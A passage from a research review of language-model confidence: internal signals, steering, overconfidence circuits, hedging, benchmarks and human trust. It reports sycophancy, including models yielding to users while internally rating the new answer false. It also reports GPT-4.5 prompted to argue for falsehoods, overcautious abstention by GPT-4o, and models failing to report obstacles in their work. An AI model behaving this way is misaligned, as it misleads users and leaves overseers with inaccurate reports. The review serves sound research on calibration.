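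Each prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a rating, which ended in a colon. A token's activations can depend only on earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break could not reflect the request that followed. Yet steering there raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but in later layers (30 to 35). Steering had no effect one token after the line break or at the token just before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first word.

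The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The confidence rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the opposite direction raised the rating. Copying between two questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts, so the activations carried information about confidence and not just about the answer's content.

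Blocking attention showed where the final colon got its information. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking its attention to the line break had no effect either, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Most of the results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

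Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on the answer's token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. But the extra information may not be about correctness, since the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Probes could also read confidence and correctness at tokens where steering had no effect, so the model apparently doesn't use the information at those tokens.

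### Confidence and the decision to answer

If a model has an internal sense of confidence, that confidence should affect other behavior, such as whether the model answers at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. The models answered the questions once without an option to abstain, then again with one. Confidence in the first round, calculated from token probabilities, predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or wording.

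GPT-4o also responded to instructions to abstain below a given confidence level, but it was far too cautious. With the threshold set at 46%, it still abstained about half the time when its confidence was 80%.

Steering changed Gemma's abstention rate from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. This result is partly circular, because the steering direction came from comparing questions on which Gemma strongly favored answering over abstaining with questions on which it barely did. Steering along that direction should change the abstention rate whether or not the direction is related to the chance of being right.

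As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers must therefore have been right roughly half the time, not much less often than the rest, so whether Gemma answered a question was only loosely related to how likely it was to be right.

Stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) followed up this odd result with eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, and was told only afterwards that it could withhold the answer. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted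 the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For token probabilities in the non-reasoning models, the difference was only about 0.015.

A gap like this can appear even when stated confidence isn't distorted. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model writes "90%" after half its answers and "60%" after the rest, and withholds the "60%" answers. Its confidence predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the AUROC for correctness is 0.30 lower, at 0.70, because many of the withheld answers are right.

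Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). So some of the variation in these models' stated confidence seems to reflect readiness to commit to an answer rather than abstain, whether or not the answer is right. The test is less informative for reasoning models, because the token probability of their final answer captures little of their uncertainty.

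The same pattern appeared in the activations of Gemma 4 31B. Just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because the decision comes from the model, while correctness depends on facts the model may not know. Steering gave further support. Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence, removed its overlap with the direction for token probabilities, and found that the remainder still changed how often Gemma abstained.

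### Where stated confidence departs from accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models have good information about their own accuracy but fail to express it. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, mostly in versions without instruction tuning. One probe read activations from a prompt that asked the model only to solve a problem, and predicted how many of 50 attempts would succeed. For Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. Another probe read activations from a prompt that asked the model only to rate its chance of solving the problem, and predicted the rating.

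The two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

The near-perpendicular angle between the accuracy and confidence probes is weak evidence that the model represents the two separately. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and two directions picked at random are nearly always close to perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give similar readings if the activations along their directions are correlated. Miao and Ungar checked for this by deleting ten directions at a time. Deleting directions that predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its predictive power, and deleting directions that predicted confidence left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The two kinds of information therefore seem largely, but not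 entirely, separate.

The relation between the model's confidence and accuracy directions also depended on the prompt. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the direction separating high from low ratings was weakly aligned with the direction separating high from low accuracy, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving hard problems inflates confidence. But their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't explain the reversal, though the different instructions might.

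Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that raise a model's stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each highly confident wrong answer with the right one and kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings. By tracing which components caused the drop, they found a circuit, a small set of connected parts that together produce a behavior. It lay mostly in the middle and later layers, and cutting it removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. At least eight of the ten most important components were the same from one dataset to another.

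If the circuit detected errors, only the right answer should have produced the drop. Zhao and colleagues tested this by trying other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B. For example, the model had wrongly said "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table's second column shows how far the preference for high ratings fell on average, in the model's internal units.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Change in preference for high ratings | Top ten components shared with the original circuit |
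|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| The right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

"Priest" lowered confidence almost as much as "politician". The circuit therefore responded to the model's own answer being replaced, and hardly at all to whether the replacement was true. This fits the earlier finding that models assign higher confidence to answers that match their own wording.

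The result covers only part of the models' behavior, because Zhao and colleagues chose cases in which inserting the truth lowered confidence. In other cases, inserting the truth raised confidence. When they ran the same search on those cases, they found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. This second circuit may well be more sensitive to truth, but they did not run the replacement test on it.

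### Hedges and numbers may take different routes

Models often hedge before they answer, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", whereas they usually give a numerical confidence rating afterwards. Ji, Yu and colleagues found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) that a model's activations at the end of a question, before it has written anything, indicate how heavily it will hedge. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they computed a direction by taking the average activations for questions that led to heavily hedged answers and subtracting the average for questions answered without doubt. Adding this direction to the activations made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction computed on TriviaQA also worked on two other sets of factual questions.

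This single direction for hedging matched the models' internal uncertainty only moderately. Ji and colleagues measured that uncertainty as semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. Its correlation with hedging averaged 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.28 for Mistral-7B. Llama's lowest figure, 0.05 on PopQA, probably exaggerates the mismatch because Llama declined to answer 43% of those questions. When every sampled answer is "I don't know", semantic entropy is low because the answers agree, even though the model is expressing high uncertainty.

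The same intervention can affect a model's hedging words and its confidence scores very differently. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. The clues settled the location in only some of the stories. The model could express doubt by writing "might", answering "I don't know", or giving a score below 5 on a five-point scale.

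The researchers identified 20 features inside Qwen3-4B that promoted words like "might". Suppressing them cut the share of suitably uncertain answers from 99% to zero. Strengthening them where the model had wrongly expressed certainty corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only one of 241 errors in the numerical score. In the cases with wrong scores, the model put an average probability of 95% on the score "5", so the features could barely shift it. Qwen3-4B is a single small model, but the result is a reason to test hedges and numerical scores separately after any calibration training.

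### Whether the findings describe one process

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from examining different stages of the model's response. Miao and Ungar recorded activations before the model answered, Kumaran and colleagues found a stored estimate just after the answer, and Zhao and colleagues traced the components active just before the model wrote its rating. All of these findings could be true of a model that first assesses its answer and then converts that assessment into a number with an upward bias. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the model chooses an answer based on the evidence, then forms an assessment that depends more on its readiness to commit to the answer than on whether the answer is correct, and that stated confidence partly reflects this assessment.

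Kumaran and colleagues showed in earlier work that the stored confidence estimate contains more than token probabilities. This reading narrows that claim, since Kumaran's later results suggest that much of the extra content concerns commitment. A confidence report can therefore reflect the stored estimate accurately and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

Miao and Ungar describe bad calibration as a failure to read out knowledge that the model has, but Kumaran's results suggest that there is sometimes little knowledge to read out. The correctness probe in Gemma 4 did about as well as a combination of the model's two kinds of stated confidence and its token probabilities, so it added almost no information about correctness beyond what was in the outputs.

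The type of question may explain the difference. Miao and Ungar's best evidence comes from problems on which a model's success rate varies widely, and a probe can predict that rate by detecting which problems look hard. Gemma 4 chose among four answers to obscure factual questions, and it is much harder to predict from the wording of such questions whether the model will be right. If so, putting the model's internal signal into words more accurately would help more with mathematics than with obscure facts. This matches the transfer experiments, in which trained models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, the source of Gemma's questions.

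The stages may also differ between models. The evidence for the overconfidence circuit comes from models with 3 billion parameters (with a partial check at 7 billion), while most of the evidence for stored confidence comes from one with 27 billion. None of these studies shows that the circuit uses the stored estimate. Looking for both in the same model would test the two-stage account much better than comparing papers does.

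### How far steering improves calibration

If a biased translation causes some of the error, correcting it inside the model should improve calibration. Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem, then steered the model's activations by the amount that would, on average, make it write that estimate. Zhao and colleagues instead scaled down the overconfidence circuit by the same proportion on every question. The table gives ECE before and after steering, using the best of several steering strengths for Zhao and colleagues' models.

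| Study | Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Miao and Ungar | Mistral-7B | MATH | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 0.360 | 0.107 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
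| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |

The reductions in ECE are large, but ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Average confidence came closer to accuracy while the individual numbers became less informative. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show how much information was lost. Platt scaling, a simple formula that rescales the finished numbers, lowered ECE on PopQA to 0.008 without changing the model's internals, though it needed a large set of answers marked right or wrong.

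Miao and Ungar's method adjusts the model's stated confidence separately for each question, so it can do more than lower the average. Their results somewhat overstate how well it would work for a user, because they averaged 50 ratings for each problem and compared that average with accuracy over 50 attempts. A user would see only one rating, with all its random variation. They also don't report how well calibrated the probe's estimates were. The steering aims to make the model repeat those estimates, so a developer might do as well by displaying them directly.

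Ji and colleagues steered hedging toward semantic entropy, which added doubt mostly to wrong answers. In Mistral-7B, the average doubt expressed, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.20 to 0.50 in wrong answers but only from 0.06 to 0.10 in right ones. The share of questions answered wrongly and without adequate hedging fell from 46.9% to 29.1%. However, the share Mistral declined to answer rose from 7.8% to 21.2%, and the share it answered correctly fell by about two percentage points.

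Researchers can shift a model's confidence on new topics, which is easier than making it accurate. Miao and Ungar computed a steering direction on mathematics and applied it to general knowledge questions from MMLU. It could move Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence rating anywhere between 4% and 76%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only between 58% and 69%. They measured calibration only on mathematics. Directions computed from the original models also changed confidence in their instruction-tuned versions.

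The steering direction's success is also limited evidence about ordinary confidence. Miao and Ungar built the direction by presenting the same question with different notes, some telling the model to be very cautious and others telling it to trust its reasoning. The direction may therefore capture instruction-following as much as the model's own uncertainty.

### Whether pressure changes the internal state

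When a model gives in to a user, it may have changed its internal assessment or only its text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied this in four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, measuring agreement with the user instead of stated confidence. In each conversation, the user talked about a topic, often one they had a personal stake in, then asked a science question about it and suggested a wrong answer. Without this pressure, the models answered the questions correctly more than half the time.

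In one conversation, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami suggested that tectonic plate boundaries cause tidal waves and sedimentation. The model's reasoning at first favored the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Then the model wrote that it was leaning toward the user's suggestion given what had happened to the village, and its probabilities shifted sharply toward that answer.

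Duszenko calls such a sentence a sycophantic anchor. To find anchors, Duszenko had each model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as an anchor if including it made right answers much rarer. The first two columns of the table compare a probe on the activations with a simple classifier that saw only which words the model had written. The last two show how well probes worked at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and at the anchor sentence. The first two columns include weaker anchors than the last two. Chance is 50% throughout.

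| Model | Probe | Words only | Probe at end of prompt | Probe at anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8B) | 91.9% | 76.7% | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen (7B) | 74.0% | 74.4% | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen (1.5B) | 75.2% | 72.3% | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| Falcon (7B) | 67.2% | 75.9% | 66.7% | 78.4% |

In Llama, the probe detected much more from the activations than the text classifier did from the words. The two methods differed little in the two Qwen models, and the text classifier did better in Falcon. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines two kinds of architecture, may store the relevant information in parts that the probe didn't read, but didn't test this. The text classifier was also a weak baseline because it ignored word order, so a careful reader might find in Llama's text some of what only the probe detected.

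Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning in all four models and isn't determined by the prompt. The figures support this best for Llama. In the other three, more than half of the probe's advantage over chance was already present before the model began to reason, so the conversation had apparently begun to shift them by then. For Qwen (1.5B), for example, the probe was 18 points above chance at the end of the prompt and 27 at the anchor.

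Tran's conversation experiment suggests that only the text changed, since Qwen2.5-7B gave in to users while rating its new answers as probably false. Likewise, a role assigned in a prompt hardly changed the output of the truth probes described earlier. Reasoning could explain why Duszenko's results differ. When a model writes a long justification for the user's answer, its later activations depend on that justification, whereas a short answer contains none to influence them. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two experiments used different models, questions and measures.

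Calibration training that teaches a model to report its internal assessment should help it resist pressure if the pressure changes only what the model says. If the pressure changes the assessment itself, even a perfectly faithful model will report the shifted confidence. Probes can't easily distinguish these cases, since the output of Tran's frozen probe rose for whatever answer the model settled on.

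### Small models and missing comparisons

Researchers need access to a model's activations for this work, so all the internal evidence here comes from open models with 1.5 to 31 billion parameters. The results for GPT-4o and other large models come only from observing their behavior. Most of the questions had short, checkable answers, so the findings may not apply to an essay or a medical consultation, where a reply makes many claims.

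None of these studies compares a model before and after calibration training, which is the greatest gap in the evidence on robustness. Zhao and colleagues propose a similar comparison that would track the overconfidence circuit through the stages of ordinary post-training. Methods such as RLCR could improve a model's assessment of its answers, or only the translation of that assessment into a number. Probe-SD, which trains a model to write what a probe reads, shows that developers can train the translation, at least for factual questions.

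The two outcomes would lead to different failures. A model that had only learned to put its internal assessment into words more accurately would be miscalibrated wherever that assessment was poor, including after a user had argued it out of a right answer. To find out which outcome has occurred, researchers could repeat the swap and steering experiments on the same model before and after training, on familiar and unfamiliar topics, and again after a user objects to an answer.

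## Evidence from released models and their users

Most of the controlled experiments so far used small open models. Evidence about the assistants people use comes from public benchmarks, developers' reports and experiments on users.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists accuracy for dozens of models and calibration error for most of them. The test has 2,500 expert questions with short, checkable answers. Each model is prompted to give a final answer and its confidence as a percentage, and a second model, o3-mini, marks the answer. The calibration error therefore measures how closely the stated percentages match accuracy, not how willing a model is to say "I don't know". The ranking depends only on accuracy, so declining a question cannot improve a model's rank.

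The error is a root-mean-square version of expected calibration error (ECE):

RMS calibration error = √[Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (accuracy of group − average confidence of group)²]

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never lower than the ECE for the same groups. In the earlier example of 200 answers labeled 90% or 50%, the ECE was 0.15 and the RMS error would be 0.21.

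The table gives nine models' results on *Humanity's Last Exam*, in percent. Scale Labs had published all of them by May 2026, and they were unchanged in late November. The last column is the sum of accuracy and RMS calibration error. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than the RMS error, so this sum is the highest average confidence that fits the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
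|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 41 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 83 | 89 |
| Nova Pro | 4 | 80 | 84 |

The more accurate models have lower calibration errors, but higher accuracy alone could explain this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy was 42 percentage points higher than Nova Pro's. If both models had stated the same high confidence after every answer, Gemini's calibration error would have been 42 points lower than Nova Pro's, but it was only 29 points lower.

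Comparing models with similar accuracy is fairer, and some of these have very different calibration errors. The second-placed model in November had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but an error of 20 instead of 51, so its average confidence was at most about 67%. Lower in the ranking, two models that got 20% and 22% of the questions right had errors of 34 and 72. These differences show that extreme overconfidence on hard questions isn't inevitable. But Scale Labs doesn't publish AUROC or Brier scores, so a model could still get a low error by giving the same confidence for every answer.

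The leaderboard's highest accuracy was 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a higher accuracy of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

How the organizers chose questions also inflates the calibration errors. They considered a short-answer question only if several leading models had failed it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, it gets 900 right. Keeping only the questions it failed leaves 100 on which it is 90% confident and always wrong. This selection must account for some of the calibration errors above 80 that Scale Labs found when it first released the test. Newer models weren't used to filter the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the older ones.

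Errors in a test's answer key have a similar effect, because they make confident right answers look overconfident. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions on *Humanity's Last Exam* could be incorrect, and the test's organizers partly replicated this finding. In September 2026 they released a corrected version with some easy questions replaced by harder ones.

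### Why abstention needs its own score

A model with a low calibration error may still fail to decline questions it can't answer correctly. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted that these two models had much lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than their predecessors. Yet o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters of them wrong.

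Factual benchmarks can test abstention by penalizing wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and "I don't know" earns nothing. One model answers 100 questions. It writes "90%" after 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and "30%" after the other 50, of which 15 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 60 − 40 = 20. A second model answers only the 50 questions that the first marked "90%", gets the same 45 right, and writes "99%" every time. It is overconfident but scores 45 − 5 = 40.

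The second model scores higher on the benchmark because it withheld the doubtful answers itself. A user of the first model could get the same 40 points by ignoring every answer marked "30%". Which model is more useful depends on whether people read the stated percentages, and neither score can substitute for the other.

### What developers test and publish

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, treats honesty as part of following the constitution. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A separate criterion rules out vague or heavily hedged answers meant to avoid controversy, so in principle a model can fail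 by hedging too much or too little. However, judging how well a model follows these rules is different from scoring its calibration.

Other published results measure related behaviors. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model hallucinates markedly less and is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, it reports that the model pushed back on false premises 77.2% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview. Neither result measures calibration. A model that wrote "95%" after every answer and ignored every objection would not be sycophantic but could still be badly overconfident.

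The headings in the robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). No heading in the chapters on safety, health, hallucinations, alignment or monitoring mentions calibration, abstention or sycophancy, although a test of one of these could appear under another heading.

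The card's hallucination chapter covers one test, based on cases that users had flagged. These cases are valuable because they come from real use, but users can flag only the errors they notice. The sample is therefore likely to lack confident mistakes on subjects the user doesn't know.

OpenAI also tests whether models report problems in their work, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". When it announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, the company said that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. A user who receives finished-looking work without such a warning has no reason to doubt it, even if the model would express low confidence when asked.

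These documents and the leaderboard leave the main robustness question mostly unanswered. Scale Labs asks for confidence once, right after a single question, and doesn't publish scores for reworded prompts, personas or objections. OpenAI's card includes multi-turn jailbreak tests and simulated hostile users in mental health conversations. A similar test could record a model's confidence and accuracy before and after users object.

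### How people respond to hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how people respond to hedges. They first gave nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models multiple-choice questions, mostly prompting them for reasoning or expressions of certainty. The models used phrases that strengthen a claim in 20% of replies and phrases that weaken it in 14%. Answers with strengthening phrases were right 53% of the time and those with weakening phrases 32%, so the wording gave some information about accuracy but was far too confident.

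The researchers then used the most common phrases in a game about the capitals of little-known countries. Twenty-five people saw only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the phrase expressed certainty or was a plain statement such as "The answer is...", and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. People therefore take an answer without a hedge as a claim of certainty, even if there is good reason to doubt it.

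New groups of 25 played 50 rounds, seeing the full answer and getting feedback in each. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up. In the first group, strong phrases always went with right answers and weak ones with wrong answers, and players chose correctly 97% of the time. In the second, the agent gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds, and only 86% of the time in the next 30, when the wording was perfectly reliable again. The third group saw five right answers with weak phrases. Its players chose correctly 66% of the time in the early rounds but recovered to 98%.

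The second group accepted 81% of confident answers when only 66% were right, which Zhou and colleagues describe as relying too much on them. But under the game's scoring, accepting every confident answer would have earned about 0.32 points per answer, compared with zero for looking it up, so players who couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong should have accepted all of them. The better evidence of harm is that performance stayed lower after the wording became reliable. This result is still tentative, because the groups were small and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out careless ones.

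### Advice from a persistently wrong assistant

Newer experiments tested whether people notice when an assistant is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rate their confidence. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. In most conditions the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, even if it was false.

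The first four discussions gave the advisor a track record, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then adopted the advisor's answer. In the "unsure" rows, the student had little confidence on the fifth question, and the advisor was wrong about half the time. In the other rows, the student had been confidently right, and the advisor was always wrong. A "hint" was a single message giving an answer without reasons.

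| Fifth question | Feedback after each question? | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and right, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Student sure and right, hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Student sure and right, hint | No | 19% | 16% |

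Students learned to trust the accurate advisor more when they got feedback, but the advisor's record made no significant difference when they didn't. Trust also started high and fell only when feedback exposed errors. The 61% in the first row is less alarming than it looks, because unsure students would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. The fourth row is more worrying, because almost half of the students gave up a correct answer they had been confident about, even after four earlier conversations in which the advisor had argued only for falsehoods.

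Students had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the first conversation, which was always about a question they felt sure of, an advisor who disagreed with them persuaded 84% when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where they were unsure, the advisor was no more persuasive when it was right. People therefore seem to detect false arguments best on topics they already know something about, where they need advice least.

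In another experiment that included feedback, students trusted AI advisors more often than human ones (83% compared with 65%). These experiments can't show how people respond to hedges, because GPT-4.5 was arguing for assigned answers instead of expressing uncertainty. An ordinary assistant also mixes errors with a lot of good advice, which may make the errors harder to notice but gives people better reason to trust it.

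### Why a hedge can lose its meaning unnoticed

A reader can't judge the word "probably" from one answer, because answers properly marked "probably" will sometimes be wrong. The reader has to check many answers and count how many are right. Suppose answers marked "probably" are right 80% of the time on history questions but only 60% of the time on legal ones. Checking ten of the legal answers may not reveal the difference, since there is about a 17% chance that eight or more will be right, as expected at 80% accuracy. If the true accuracy were 80%, there would be about a 12% chance that six or fewer would be right.

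Zhou and colleagues' game was much easier than judging an assistant's hedges in everyday use. Players got immediate feedback, every question was of the same type, and in the calibrated version answers with strong phrases were always right and answers with weak ones always wrong. Players still needed about 20 rounds to use the phrases almost perfectly. Someone who asks an assistant about a lease, a rash and a recipe in the same week sees only a few hedges on each subject and may never learn which answers were right. If the accuracy behind each hedge varies by topic, as the studies of general chat models found, that person could even misjudge the answer about the lease by relying on experience with recipes.

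### Tracing overconfidence to its cause

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the source of overconfident wording. Among GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, versions trained only on text used more weakening than strengthening phrases, while versions trained on human preferences used more strengthening phrases. In the preference data behind one open reward model, weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so annotators seem to have disliked expressions of uncertainty without favoring expressions of certainty.

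The difference of about half a percentage point is small, and hedged texts may have lost for other reasons, such as containing less information. A test of the reward model itself isolated the wording better. The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. However, it rated fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, so it may treat complete replies differently. Leng and colleagues' comparison of identical replies with different confidence scores is stronger evidence that reward models can favor confidence.

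Such comparisons require access to the training data or to earlier versions of a model, which a benchmark score for a finished product doesn't provide. When a model answers a Humanity's Last Exam question wrongly and states 90% confidence, it may be accurately reporting a mistaken internal confidence, or it may be misreporting its internal confidence. Scale Labs collects only one confidence statement per question, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The second-placed model's low error is just as hard to explain from outside. Its developer may have trained it for calibration, or it may just write lower numbers in response to this prompt.
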